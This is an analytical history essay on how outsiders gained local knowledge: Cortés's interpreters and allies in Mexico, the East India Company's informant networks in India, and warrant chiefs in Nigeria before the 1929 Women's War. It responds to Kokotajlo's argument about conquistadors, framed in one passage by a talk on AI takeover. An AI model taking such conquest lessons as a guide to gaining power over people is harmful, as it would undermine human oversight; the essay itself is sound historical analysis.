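Cortés went next to Cholula, a city that had left its alliance with Tlaxcala a year or two earlier and sided with Moctezuma. The Tlaxcalans warned him that 50,000 of Moctezuma's soldiers were hiding nearby, and that the Cholulans had dug pits for his horses and piled stones on their roofs. When he arrived, he saw some pits, blocked streets and stones. Then a Cholulan woman told Malintzin that an attack was coming and offered to shelter her. Malintzin told Aguilar, who told Cortés. Cortés seized a local man and questioned him in private, and the man confirmed the plan. Cortés then locked up the city's nobles and ordered an attack on the crowd outside. By his own count, more than 3,000 people died in two hours.

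Hassig finds no evidence of the hidden army and doubts that Moctezuma could have raised one in time. But the massacre was very useful to Tlaxcala. It removed an enemy one day's march away, probably put Maxixcatl's relatives back in power there, and committed the Spaniards to war with Moctezuma. Restall goes further and argues, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's summary, that the Tlaxcalans planned the massacre by themselves. In Diego Muñoz Camargo's Tlaxcalan history, the Tlaxcalans openly ask Cortés for revenge after the Cholulans mutilate their ambassador. But Muñoz Camargo was born ten years after these events and had married into the Tlaxcalan nobility, and Fitch (2004) warns in *What Happened in Cholula* that his account is very biased.

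Some evidence points the other way. Cortés wrote that Moctezuma's envoys proposed going to Cholula, that the Tlaxcalans begged him not to, and that the envoys later admitted the soldiers near the city were Moctezuma's, though acting without orders. These claims rest on Cortés's own account, and he had a massacre to justify. But Townsend accepts that Cholula organised an attack, despite distrusting much of the letter. Archaeologists have found over 600 skeletons that they presume to be victims, according to the Latin American Research Centre in Calgary. The skeletons are evidence of the killing, but they cannot show whether there was a plot.

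Cortés could not have known for certain either whether the Cholulans planned to attack. He seems to have had four separate confirmations, but the Tlaxcalans had told him what to look for before he saw the pits, and a frightened prisoner had good reason to agree with his questioner. At Tlaxcala the predicted attack had come that night and confirmed the spies' story, but at Cholula he struck first, so nobody could learn whether an attack was coming. If the report was false, the Cholulans suffered for the mistake, while Cortés still gained a frightened city and a firmer alliance with Tlaxcala.

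### Ruling through Moctezuma

The envoys recommended a road to the capital. Cortés had meanwhile sent ten men to find out why a nearby mountain was smoking. On the way they noticed another road, which their local guides said was better. Cortés took it, and later concluded that the envoys' road would have led him into an ambush.

All this questioning gave Moctezuma plenty of warning. His painters had recorded the number of men, horses and boats on the coast, and messengers reported on every town the Spaniards visited. In a Nahuatl account from the 1550s, he is anguished to hear that "many and persistent inquiries" are being made about him, although Townsend regards that part as largely legend. She thinks he let the Spaniards in because he had no safe way to use the warning. A battle outside the capital would have caused enormous casualties, and the subject towns would have seen that he could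 not win easily. Lee expects exposure to defeat an outsider, but Cortés was exposed early and still reached the capital.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519. By his own account, he took Moctezuma prisoner six days later because he thought all the lands subject to Moctezuma would then submit more easily. If his account is true, he was ruling through an existing government. He would not have needed to know which villages owed cotton as tribute, because Moctezuma's officials already knew.

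The arrest probably did not happen, at least not on that date. Townsend notes that the Spaniards depended on the city for every meal, had one translator, and were outnumbered about 500 to one. Cortés sent nobody news of his triumph for months, and in his letter Moctezuma is a prisoner in one passage and in charge in the next. Cortés also had a legal motive for the story. The king of Spain could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so Cortés needed to show that Moctezuma had submitted early and his people had rebelled later. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when a second Spanish army, under Pánfilo de Narváez, landed to arrest Cortés. Restall, according to Cañizares-Esguerra, thinks Moctezuma was never a prisoner and kept the Spaniards near his zoo as curiosities. Townsend's version seems the most likely, because many sworn witnesses later described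 a round-the-clock guard on Moctezuma in the spring of 1520.

On her dating, Cortés spent most of the winter as a guest, consulting mapmakers, sending men to look at nearby towns and collecting gold. He can have ruled through a captive for only a few weeks before he marched to the coast, where he defeated Narváez and took over his army. In his absence the garrison attacked dancers at a religious festival, and the city revolted. *Cortés Learns of Revolt in Tenochtitlan* (Fitch, 2004) shows from Cortés's letter that his messenger took twelve days to go to the capital and return with the news. Cortés had seized the empire's ruler without gaining his authority, and when Moctezuma asked his people from a rooftop to stop fighting, they ignored him. Moctezuma died, and the Spaniards fled the city at night. By Hassig's count, more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died by the time the survivors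 reached Tlaxcala.

### Who used whom

Kokotajlo estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies fought in the final siege, which makes the Spaniards at most about one soldier in eighty. He does not repeat the story that 500 Spaniards toppled the empire, which the archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls a "blatant falsehood".

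Cortés's allies had aims of their own. Before renewing the alliance in 1520, the Tlaxcalans demanded lordship over Cholula and two other cities. In Tetzcoco, a member of the ruling family named Ixtlilxochitl joined Cortés against the city's legitimate king. Restall therefore describes the siege as a war among Nahua factions that the Spaniards did not control. The siege plan required little detailed local knowledge. Tenochtitlan imported much of its food and had to bring in drinking water, so anyone who held the causeways and the lake could starve it. Tlaxcalan labourers cut the timber for thirteen small warships to blockade the city.

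Townsend thinks this picture underrates the Spaniards. Allies drifted away after defeats, and on her reading of Cortés they came back when a new ship arrived with powder and crossbows. They could see that Spanish ships might go on bringing men and horses indefinitely, but not where the ships came from. Moctezuma had told priests and sages to search their records for the strangers, and they had found nothing useful. Europeans, by contrast, could already see Aztec goldwork, which the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired at an exhibition in Brussels in July 1520, while the war was still undecided.

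So the local people knew far more about Mexico than Cortés did, but neither side knew enough about the other. The Tlaxcalans judged correctly that the Spaniards could help them destroy Tenochtitlan, but they misjudged what would happen afterwards because they had never encountered an ally with an overseas empire behind it. Moctezuma made a similar mistake when he let Cortés into the city. Even on Restall's account, this was a "monumental miscalculation", according to *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (Eakin, 2018), another review of the book.

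By the spring of 1521 Cortés seems to have understood Tlaxcalan politics well enough to interfere in them. Maxixcatl had died, leaving a boy as heir, and Xicotencatl was becoming dominant. Cortés called the Tlaxcalan armies to the lake and then hanged Xicotencatl for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge, because nobody punished other allies for leaving and Xicotencatl supposedly left without his men. The accuser was Maxixcatl's general, who had the most to gain. After two years in the country, Cortés may still have been settling someone else's quarrel, although this time he also had his own reason.

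### Five hundred local warriors

Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly, and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known it much better than Cortés did. He concludes that technology was necessary but not sufficient, and that the conquest also took skill in strategy and diplomacy. He thinks the conquistadors knew when they could break their word and which outrages people would tolerate because Spaniards had done this sort of thing before and the locals had not.

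The guess about the 500 warriors is plausible, but warriors from Cempoala would have differed from Cortés in more than local knowledge. They would have lacked ships, reinforcements and a distant king to speak for, and Kokotajlo himself suggests that claiming to speak for a king helped Cortés get an audience. They would also have belonged to one side in every local quarrel. A stranger could offer protection to Cempoala, friendship to Tlaxcala and respect to Moctezuma in the same month, partly because nobody knew what he wanted. The thought experiment suggests that local knowledge alone would not have been enough, but it cannot show that Cortés could have managed without the local knowledge of Malintzin and the Tlaxcalans.

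In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put more emphasis on allies. He described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", where each victory brings allies for the next. This fits Mexico well, and it means the conqueror's ignorance matters less as the conquest proceeds, because each ally brings people who know the next valley. Asked about conquistadors who failed, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Conquerors who rely on learning after they arrive still need people to learn from and enough food to last until they find them.

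Kokotajlo's second example is Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro invited the emperor Atahualpa to a meeting, seized him in an ambush that took an afternoon, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spaniards then ruled through other Inca nobles. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards did not complete their control of the region until 1572. Kokotajlo presumes that Pizarro had learned from Cortés's example, so Pizarro probably arrived with a method and needed only the local details.

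Afonso de Albuquerque, the third example, wanted ports rather than territory. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to capture the harbours through which the Indian Ocean's trade passed, so that nobody else could trade there. This was denial through chokepoints, which states did centuries later with payment networks. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon. Local allies and advisers were crucial to his success. Timoja, a Hindu sea captain, urged him to attack Goa in 1510 and helped him take it. The Portuguese had also spent about a century capturing ports and building forts around Africa, so Albuquerque is weak evidence that a campaign can succeed after starting with very little information. His assault on Aden failed in 1513, which left the Red Sea route open to his rivals, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed the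 plan by then.

### Disease

Smallpox is a common explanation for all this. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, the epidemic left the Aztecs "unable to defend themselves". When readers raised the point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he later withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. He also points out in his essay that plague played no part in Albuquerque's success.

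The timing of the epidemic partly supports Kokotajlo's argument about Mexico. Smallpox arrived with Narváez's men and was widespread in Tenochtitlan by the autumn of 1520. By then Cortés had already found his interpreters, allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital and lost it. Disease therefore cannot explain how he learned what he needed or how he first got in. It may well explain why his second attempt succeeded, since it killed Moctezuma's successor Cuitlahuac and many of the city's defenders. But it also killed Maxixcatl, Cortés's best friend in Tlaxcala, and Townsend notes that one can argue it weakened both sides about equally. Kokotajlo should still probably have kept his caveat, because both of his examples of conquering an empire involved an epidemic, and his example without one was a man seeking harbours.

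### Native lords after 1521

Kokotajlo writes of Cortés, "Two years later, he ruled the place." That is true of the capital, but elsewhere the Spaniards left most native lords in position and collected tribute and labour through them, much as Moctezuma had done. The Spaniards broke the treaties with their allies, but took more direct control only slowly.

The Spaniards also remained easy to fool. When Franciscan friars opened a school and Cortés ordered the nobles to send their sons, families sent servants instead, confident that the Spaniards wouldn't notice. One of the friars, Townsend's source for the story, recalled that hardly anyone paid attention to the priests for the first five years. In 1536, fifteen years after the conquest, the Franciscans founded a formal school for noblemen's sons, who were worth educating because people still followed their families. In Tlaxcala, Maxixcatl's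 province became dominant in the early colonial period, so he benefited locally from backing the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalan nobility outlasted everyone who had fought in the war, and Fitch notes that by the end of the century even the Tlaxcalans were having doubts about Spanish rule.

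## The East India Company's informants in India, 1780–1858

Cortés learned what he needed from two interpreters and a changing set of allies, while the East India Company could hire professionals. London merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade in Asia, but it also kept an army. After victories at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, it took over the government of Bengal, a rich province of the declining Mughal empire. By 1818 it controlled most of India, either directly or through treaties that left Indian princes on their thrones.

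In *Empire and Information*, the Cambridge historian C. A. Bayly (1997) attributes much of the East India Company's success in India to its access to news. Indian rulers had long used newswriters, runners, spies and secretaries to watch their rivals and their own officials, and the Company took over these networks. In the chapter *Misinformation and failure on the fringes of empire*, Bayly ranks information with British command of the seas and the taxes of Bengal as reasons the Company won India.

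At first the Company lacked this advantage. Bayly writes in his chapter on the conquest that as late as 1785 the British knew little about India beyond Bengal, Banaras, Madras, Bombay and a few other centres, although they had traded there for more than a century and a half. Between 1778 and 1783 they fought Mysore, a southern kingdom, and the Marathas, who dominated the west and centre. Fast enemy cavalry caught the Company's armies unprepared and nearly ruined the campaigns. By 1808 the Maratha ruler Jaswant Rao Holkar was remarking on the invaders' habit of getting "intelligence of all occurrences and transactions in every quarter".

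Indian armies were meanwhile closing the gap in weapons, so better guns cannot easily explain the Company's growing success. Bayly concludes that knowledge was a condition of conquest and not just a result of it. It was probably both, since every new territory gave the Company more tax revenue to spend on informants and more people to ask. Roque (2016), in an admiring review, adds that Bayly says almost nothing about the two centuries of Portuguese dealings with Indian networks before British rule.

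### Newswriters, runners and secretaries

The Company's political representative at an Indian court, called the Resident, relied on newswriters, runners and secretaries. A newswriter, or *akhbar nawis*, lived at a ruler's court and reported what happened there, often daily. A runner, or *harkara*, carried letters and usually spied as well. A secretary, or *munshi*, could write the elaborate Persian that Indian courts used for diplomacy.

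*The Office of Akhbār Nawīs* (Fisher 1993) describes how the Residents gradually took control of the newswriters, whom Mughal emperors had appointed to collect particular kinds of information, and redefined their office. Indian rulers had mainly wanted to catch officials who misbehaved or oppressed the weak, whereas the Company wanted to know which armies were moving and which princes were about to form alliances. In 1799, for example, the Resident at Poona, the Maratha capital, heard from his munshi that two Maratha leaders were plotting to attack the ruler of Hyderabad and join forces with Mysore. The munshi had learned of the plot from a friend who worked for a rival power.

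Bayly thinks such warnings, rather than a lack of patriotism, explain why the Indian states never formed a general alliance against the British. In his account, the Company kept finding out about their coalitions early. If he is right, much of the network's value lay in stopping opponents from combining.

A foreign firm could hire these people because they did not belong to any one state. Bayly explains in his opening chapter, *Prologue*, that Indian kingdoms had fewer officials in the countryside than most European ones, so rulers depended on informal networks of knowledgeable people. These networks had turned against Mughal rulers before they served the British. Some were businesses. In 1810, six people in the town of Mirzapur alone ran postal services for merchants and other customers, according to the notes to Bayly's earlier article, *Knowing the Country* (1993).

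The Company also paid well. A senior writer or agent usually earned 300 rupees a month. By comparison, the adventurer Hyder Hearsey, whose letters Cowan (2026) quotes in *Before and after the Gorkha War, 1814-1816*, thought six rupees a month would be enough to recruit a hill soldier. One valued official's family got a large estate, and the man who ran the post at Cuttack received compensation for losses on duty. Runners ranked much lower, and many came from despised castes.

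Company officials found it harder to check information than to pay for it. In 1808 they had to judge a report that Ranjit Singh, the ruler of the Punjab, was intriguing with a Maratha prince. One doubt was whether the runner could have travelled from Lahore to Benares in 35 days, or from Kabul to Agra in 38. This was a good test because it required no knowledge of the intrigue. Residents also developed elaborate ways to spot forged letters, but they had no comparable test for rumour, which they tended to dismiss as gossip or enemy invention. Wilkinson (2023), in *Negotiating the Disinformation Order*, concludes from their papers that collecting intelligence troubled them less than deciding what to do with it. The Residents were unreliable informants too, since they sometimes misrepresented their own activities to their superiors in Calcutta.

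An earlier article by Wilkinson, *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (2019), examines relations between Residents and their munshis. A Resident had to let his munshi handle business that required a knowledge of court manners, while appearing to be in charge. Economists model this choice between asking and delegating, but the Resident had to make it daily and in public. Some munshis stayed for thirty years, and the Company dismissed others for corruption. The prospect of a long career probably did more to keep munshis honest than any single check, since they had much to lose from one discovered lie.

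Even so, a munshi could have divided loyalties. Abdul Kader Khan accepted a land grant from the ruler of Awadh, a large northern state, while working confidentially for the British Resident at that ruler's court. The Company investigated, but it was still drawing on his knowledge of the Nepalese border in 1815, evidently because such expertise was scarce.

The British could not buy some kinds of knowledge. Indian rulers knew their own nobles in detail and learned more by marrying and worshipping among the people they governed. News also passed through bazaars and the women who arranged marriages. The British did not belong to most of these circles. Roque notes that they never understood the politics hidden in the flowery style of Persian letters, even though they paid people to write them.

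Reviewers have found this account too gentle. In Times Higher Education's *All ears to the ground* (1997), the South Asia historian David Arnold praised the book but called its version of the colonial encounter "reassuringly civilised", and found it hard to reconcile with the hatred and crude repression of the period. Roque likewise thinks Bayly's phrase for relations between British and Indian experts, an "unequal dialogue", is vague about violence. The objection matters here because a munshi negotiating for the Company and the people who answered his questions all knew it had a large army nearby, so he was not simply selling a service.

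### Nepal, Burma and the Punjab

Bayly's main evidence is a comparison between regions. On the plains of north India, the Company could enter the existing networks, and it expanded quickly. In Nepal in 1814–16, in Burma in 1824–26 and on the north-western frontier, including the Punjab, it often could not, and faced what Bayly calls a "virtual information famine", because its enemies controlled the flow of news better or because there were no established lines of communication to tap.

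Roque's claim that poor intelligence explains why Europeans failed to conquer the hill regions goes too far. Nepal lost the hill provinces of Kumaon and Garhwal, Burma gave up two coastal provinces, and the Company annexed the Punjab in 1849. Bayly's *Conclusion* claims only that conquest in such places was difficult and costly. He adds elsewhere that the accumulated cost of these failures weakened the Company's government.

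Nepal is the best documented of the three. Its kings came from Gorkha, a small hill state that had conquered the Kathmandu valley and then expanded along the Himalayas, taking Kumaon in 1791 and Garhwal in 1804. By 1814 Nepal and the Company were quarrelling over the fertile lowlands between them.

It was hard to ask questions in Kathmandu. Francis Buchanan Hamilton, a Scottish doctor who became the Company's main adviser on Nepal, spent fourteen months there in 1802 and 1803. In *An Account of The Kingdom of Nepal*, he writes that he employed Ramajai Batacharji, a Brahman from Calcutta, to gather what information he could "without alarming a jealous government". The two men then spent two years on the frontier questioning refugees and travellers.

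Kumaon was much easier. Cowan uses the Company's published papers to dispute the idea that it fought the war in an intelligence vacuum. In June 1814 the government invited anyone with relevant information to send it in. Thomas Rutherford, a medical man who ran a trading post at the foot of the Kumaon hills, was among those who replied. He bought hemp by advancing money to farmers, so he already had agents throughout the hills, whom he described as almost naturalised. Within months he supplied routes and a list of landowners. A hemp buyer has ordinary reasons to ask who owns land and which roads are open, so Rutherford could learn a great deal without raising suspicion.

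The Company's best informant on Kumaon was Harak Dev Joshi, an exiled local nobleman. Joshi had encouraged the Gorkhas to invade Kumaon, had fled when they turned on him, and now offered to help the British invade it. William Fraser, a British official who interviewed him in 1814, noted that Joshi was "an interested person" in political matters but that his historical and statistical facts were reliable.

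That was a sensible way to use a biased adviser, although Fraser may have misjudged which of Joshi's claims to trust. The facts Joshi supplied included an encouraging account of Kumaon's trade with Tibet, which was one of the Company's reasons for wanting Kumaon. Cowan shows that the British had sound knowledge of the passes and rivers before their own surveyor arrived. But the governor-general never gained the monopoly of the shawl-wool trade that he had hoped for.

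The campaign went badly at first. *The Anglo-Gorkha Wars* (Shah, 2013) says the Company attacked at several points because it was unsure of the enemy's strength and knew little about the terrain. General Gillespie took about 3,500 men against some 600 defenders at the hill fort of Nalapani, attacked before his whole force was in place, and died in the assault. The fort held out for another month. The same force, now under General Martindell, failed in its first attack on the hill of Jaithak and then did almost nothing for months. The largest force, which had orders to march on Kathmandu, never began the march.

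David Ochterlony, who commanded in the far west, also fought in unfamiliar hills, but he surveyed the ground first, built roads and used elephants to drag heavy guns within range of the forts. He copied the Gorkhas' methods of building stockades. He also won over the local rajas, some of whom already hated the Gorkhas, and forced others to change sides. One of these, the ruler of Bilaspur, had been supplying the Gorkha commander Amar Singh Thapa. His defection left Amar Singh isolated, and Amar Singh surrendered in May 1815. Ochterlony is a good example of a commander who acquired local knowledge when he needed it, though he had far more men than his opponent and was able to take six months over the campaign.

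According to a British gazetteer that Cowan quotes, local men in Kumaon deserted the Gorkha army, and villagers brought the British food and told them about every enemy movement. The Gorkha governor withdrew across the border river on 14 May.

Cowan's evidence limits Bayly's description of a famine but does not refute it. Most of the evidence concerns provinces that the Gorkhas had conquered within living memory and governed harshly, and much of it comes from men who were advertising their own usefulness to the government. The Company knew far less about the country around Kathmandu, where the army made no progress. On the whole, the war supports Bayly, because the British did better where people would talk to them.

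But people informed on rulers they hated, and hated rulers are also easier to beat. The villagers who reported Gorkha movements would have withheld food and recruits from the Gorkhas whether or not the British learned anything from them. Information and victory may therefore have had a common cause. The comparison with the plains raises the same doubt, because rulers there who could not keep their runners loyal may also have had trouble keeping their soldiers loyal. Shah attributes the outcome in Nepal mainly to Gorkha weakness, since a poor hill state was trying to hold more territory than it could supply. Gillespie's main mistake at Nalapani was haste, so ignorance does not explain every British failure either.

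The British had almost no local informants in Burma. An expedition landed at Rangoon in May 1824 expecting to find boats, food and people willing to help, but the Burmese authorities had emptied the town. The troops stayed there through the rains, and disease killed many more of them than the fighting did. Burma did not make peace until February 1826. Its government had denied the invaders local knowledge by moving the residents away, and few Indian princes could have counted on their subjects to obey such an order. The monsoon and the distance from Calcutta would have made the campaign expensive even with good informants.

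Historians also disagree about how much knowledge mattered. Peers, in *Between Mars and Mammon*, stresses the army instead, and points out that both soldiers and civilians believed Britain could hold India only by force. Peers argues that the army's priority in the Company's budget and plans helps explain why the Company went to war in Burma. The regional comparison has too few cases, with too many differences between them, to show how much each factor contributed. But it is hard to argue that British military strength was enough on its own, because much the same army performed very differently once it left the plains.

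### From informants to surveys

After about 1830 the Company relied more on written and printed knowledge. Its officials surveyed land by trigonometry, recorded who held rights in each field, and compiled agricultural statistics. Guido Abbattista, in a chapter of Griffo and Tagliaferri's *From the History of the Empire to World History* (2019), connects the change to a belief in "useful knowledge", the Western science and schooling that officials expected to improve India. Indian experts still supplied much of what the Company recorded, but they lost standing. Officials also kept reading the daily reports of court newswriters for years, according to a study of an early Delhi newspaper, *The Dehli Urdu Akhbar*.

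The new records suited a government that needed to collect taxes every year. A survey can cover thousands of villages in the same terms, and officials can keep using it after its author has gone home. But Bayly thinks the British lost much of their deeper social knowledge. British society in India became more hierarchical and government more routine, so officials had less contact with Indians who might have informed them. Their sources below the district office remained limited.

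Hayek's objection to statistics applies to these records, which also contained only answers to questions that somebody had thought to put on the form. A munshi with friends at court could warn a Resident, without being asked, about a plot that would not appear in a table of crop yields.

The British were also quickest to panic where they knew least. They were periodically alarmed about hidden conspiracies in India, and Bayly calls this "information panic". He traces their stereotypes of criminal guilds, fanatics and well-poisoners to the distance between district officials and the people who knew the neighbourhood. The most famous stereotype was of the Thugs, supposedly a hereditary brotherhood of stranglers. Outsiders with little local knowledge can, it seems, collect many confident reports about a threat they have largely imagined.

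The historian Sir John Kaye saw the campaign against the Thugs as proof of progress. According to Bayly's chapter on the rebellion, Kaye wrote in 1853 that the British had only very recently thought it worthwhile to learn about the people of India, and now had "remarkable intelligence" about criminal conspiracies.

### The rebellion of 1857

Four years later, in May 1857, Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied at Meerut and marched to Delhi, and the revolt spread across much of north India. Kaye now believed that the British were fighting blind. He was struck by the "almost electric" speed with which news of British disasters travelled among Indians, and he blamed religious societies, Muslim scholars and servants of the declining courts for carrying sedition from place to place. Many officials agreed that the British had failed to gather and analyse intelligence.

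Bayly accepts that the British did not foresee the revolt, and thinks this was partly because they misread what informants told them. But he attributes the picture of a sudden intelligence failure to "Anglo-Indian mythology". Kaye's secret messengers closely resemble the disguised priests and holy men who, Bayly writes elsewhere, were a constant fear of colonial officials. In Abbattista's summary of Bayly's account, the deeper problem was that the British could hardly conceive of a great uprising, because they were convinced that Western knowledge was superior and that Indian society was inert. Better spies would not have helped much if nobody in authority could believe their reports.

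Arnold notes that the rebels used modern communications, including the new postal service and printing presses, along with placards and proclamations. The British had built or encouraged some of these channels but could not control what people sent through them. Bayly also argues that dissidents did not see themselves as opposing progress. In their view, Indian forms of knowledge were still alive, and their rulers were foreigners who governed by abstract rules.

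Even so, calling 1857 a crisis of information risks understating it. The Company's soldiers were mostly Indian, and its hold on the country depended on their obedience. When they rebelled, the Company lost its means of coercion in the affected districts as well as its sources of news. Even if the government had learned in April that its own army was unreliable, that knowledge alone would not have solved the problem.

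Roque attributes the British recovery to the electric telegraph, which connected them to a communication system that reached far beyond the rebel districts. The British could use the telegraph to summon and coordinate troops, but they returned to informants to learn what was happening inside a rebel city. During the siege of Delhi, the cavalry officer William Hodson ran the army's intelligence with the help of Rajab Ali, a Muslim scholar who had agents within the walls. Delhi fell in September 1857 to a force that included many men from the Punjab, which the Company had annexed only eight years before.

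In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's powers to the Crown, which ruled India until 1947, in large part through the princes who had stayed loyal. By the 1860s, according to Arnold, the new government was already failing in its efforts to control the Indian press.

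## Appointed chiefs in south-eastern Nigeria and the Women's War of 1929

Britain governed Nigeria, like much of India, by indirect rule, in which an outside power rules through local authorities it recognises or appoints. Frederick Lugard, Nigeria's first governor, developed the method in the north, where Muslim rulers called emirs already had officials, courts and taxes. Most communities in the south-east had no such rulers, so the British appointed chiefs. In November 1929 women there began protesting against those chiefs and a rumoured tax. Within a month the protest had spread across a region of about two million people.

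### Lugard's system and its cost

Lugard's *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1926) describes "a single Government" in which British officials and African chiefs had separate duties. An emir appointed district heads, who collected taxes through village heads. A British Resident, like those at Indian courts, advised the emir. The emir had to follow this advice on general policy but issued the orders as his own. He could not keep an army or impose taxes, and the governor could depose him.

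In the larger states, half of the tax went to the emir's treasury, which paid him, his judges and his police. Local taxpayers therefore funded most of their own administration, and Britain needed very few officials. *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) reports that Nigeria had one British administrator for roughly every 56,000 Africans in about 1937. The staff was even thinner in the south-western province of Oyo, where the Oxford scholar Margery Perham counted twelve officers for nearly 1.5 million people, with about three away at any time (*Native Administration in Nigeria*, 1937). The officers could manage because Yoruba chiefs and courts already knew the people and had their obedience.

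Lugard also expected the chiefs to supply news. He argued that an uprising against the British would sweep the chiefs away too, and that they could not fail to hear of discontent, so the government "cannot be taken by surprise". He warned against imposing a model that did not suit local custom, and wrote that a chief the people disliked would struggle to assert authority. But in 1914, when Britain merged its northern and southern territories, Lugard's own government began to apply northern principles in the south-east.

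### Villages without chiefs

The main peoples of the south-east were the Igbo and the Ibibio. The 1931 census put them at 3.2 million and 750,000, nearly a million fewer in total than in 1921. Perham thought the 1931 total was almost certainly too low, which suggests that officials had little contact with the villages.

C. K. Meek, a government anthropologist, later studied the Igbo town of Nsukka. A resident named Ugu belonged to an extended family of 111 people. Six such families formed a kindred, a group that claimed a common ancestor, and the town was made up of larger groups of several kindreds each. Elders, priests and men who had paid for titles shared authority, and women had their own organisations. The whole town seldom met. In Ugu's family, the head's younger brother held a title that made him the spokesman to strangers, including British officers. A visitor who did not know this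 could easily have mistaken him for the chief.

The British wanted someone to give orders to, so they chose men and gave them warrants to sit as judges in new Native Courts. A court area might contain 100,000 people, some of whom had to walk twenty or thirty miles to a hearing. Perham relates that some of these warrant chiefs had standing in their own small group but none outside it. Others were "clever, pushing men" who had caught a European officer's attention or bribed a public meeting to choose them.

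British officers presided over the courts until 1914, after which much of the power passed to the court clerks, who could read and write, understood the procedure and were always there. Some chiefs called the clerk "Master". The chiefs had formal authority, in the economists' terms, but the clerk often had the real authority. Court messengers abused their position so badly that an official report in 1922 called them "licensed libertines". Warrant chiefs imposed unfair rules and imprisoned their critics, according to The National Archives' *Ogu Umunwanyi, Ekong Iban, Women’s War*. The government also demanded labour for building roads and carrying loads, and a chief who chose the labourers could spare his friends or take payment from anyone who wanted to stay at home.

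Officials had few ways of hearing about this. As late as 1937 none of them had mastered Igbo, which uses tone to distinguish meanings and has many dialects. People were reluctant to discuss their customs because some, such as killing twins, were crimes under British law. The warrant chiefs owed their positions to the government and had little reason to report that their neighbours despised them.

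But the government knew something was wrong. The 1922 report said that many warrant chiefs were unpopular and unrepresentative. The governor, Hugh Clifford, repeated its criticisms in public, yet the warrant chiefs were still in office in 1929.

### A count of women and goats

Reform began when officials decided that proper local governments would need treasuries funded by direct taxation, which the south-east had never had. When a senior officer toured the region to discuss the plan, warrant chiefs predicted that their people would kill them, and some offered to hand back their caps of office. In Warri, west of the Igbo heartland, people boycotted trade and the courts for several months in 1927. The government enrolled 500 extra police and collected the tax across the south-east in 1928 without serious trouble.

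The colonial government had prepared for the tax by counting the men. In part of Owerri province in 1926, officials hid the purpose of the count to avoid obstruction and let people think it was only a census. The men had to pay the tax two years later.

In September 1929 Captain J. Cook took temporary charge of Bende, a division of the same province. He found the lists of taxable men confusing and ordered a fuller count that included women, children and livestock. The government had no plan to tax women, but women had seen what followed the last supposedly harmless count. They were also becoming poorer. Prices for palm oil and palm kernels, the region's main products, fell by up to 12 per cent that year, according to History Today's *The Women’s War Breaks Out*. New customs duties also made imported goods more expensive.

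Women in the village of Oloko met and agreed to wait for definite proof before acting. On 23 November Mark Emeruwa, a mission teacher working for the warrant chief Okugo, told a woman named Nwanyeruwa to count her goats, sheep and people. Nwanyeruwa, who was pressing palm oil, asked him whether anyone had counted his mother. They seized each other by the throat, though accounts differ on who started the fight.

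That night women "sat on" Emeruwa, a customary punishment in which they sang and danced around a man's house until morning. They went on to Okugo's compound, where his people fought back with sticks and arrows. The women accused Okugo of assault, and about ten thousand of them gathered at the district office. A British officer arrested him and threw the chief's cap to the crowd. A court sentenced Okugo to two years in prison.

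Fifty women then took the train to Port Harcourt to ask the Resident whether the government would tax them. He truthfully told them it would not, and other officials said the same, but the women did not believe them. Because of its earlier deception, the government had no way to prove it was telling the truth.

### How the news travelled

Markets stood every few miles in the palm forest, and thousands of women met in them to trade and talk. The rumour crossed the district in a few days. Women also sent palm leaves from village to village, on this occasion as a sign of trouble and a call for help. Kinship probably helped too, because people had to marry outside their kindred, so a village's wives had relatives in several other places. Women from a wide area sent money to Nwanyeruwa.

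Officials could see some of the signals without understanding them. In Ibibio country, women marched with their faces blackened and young ferns tied round their heads. Nearly every African witness later took the ferns to mean war, but Perham writes that no European had known exactly what they meant.

In the second week of December about ten thousand women gathered at Aba, a trading town on the railway. They looted European shops and a bank and released prisoners. The women of Oloko sent a telegram asking them to stop, because their own tax complaint had been settled. Elsewhere women mostly attacked the Native Courts and the warrant chiefs. They raided courts at sixteen centres and wrecked or burned most of them, but did not seriously injure anyone.

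The protest spread into Calabar province, where the Resident had ordered a similar count. When some villagers fled into the bush with their animals, a junior officer counted their houses and the pegs for tethering goats.

On 15 December soldiers at Utu Etim Ekpo fired on a crowd with rifles and a machine gun and killed 18 women. The next day, at Opobo, a district officer met the women's leaders to write down their demands. The leaders asked for six typed copies, then for envelopes and stamps, while a crowd of about fifteen hundred pressed against the fence. When women struck at the district officer with sticks, an army lieutenant shot one of the leaders and his troops fired two volleys. Thirty-one women and one man died. Two more women had died after a British doctor's car knocked them down near the start of the unrest, which brings the total to 52. In late January a minister still gave Parliament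 a total of 48, according to Hansard (1930), the official record of its debates.

The women had misjudged the British as well. Many were certain that soldiers would not shoot women, and some compared themselves to vultures, which nobody harmed even when they took food from the market. Perham suggests they may have remembered that British troops had mostly spared women during the conquest.

By 20 December the army had regained control. The government then punished whole communities, burning huts and destroying property.

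### Who could have seen it coming

The colonial secretary in London said that disturbances led by women were unknown in Nigeria or elsewhere in the empire, but the government's own inquiry described several from the 1920s. In April 1925 about 3,000 women protested against market tolls, and that November bands of dancing women crossed the region calling for a return to older customs. After one protest over tolls, women refused to sell food to white residents. British Online Archives' *The Women’s War in Colonial Nigeria, 1929* reports that Madam Chinwe led other women in petitioning British officials in 1928. Officials knew of these events but did not recognise them as the work of a political organisation.

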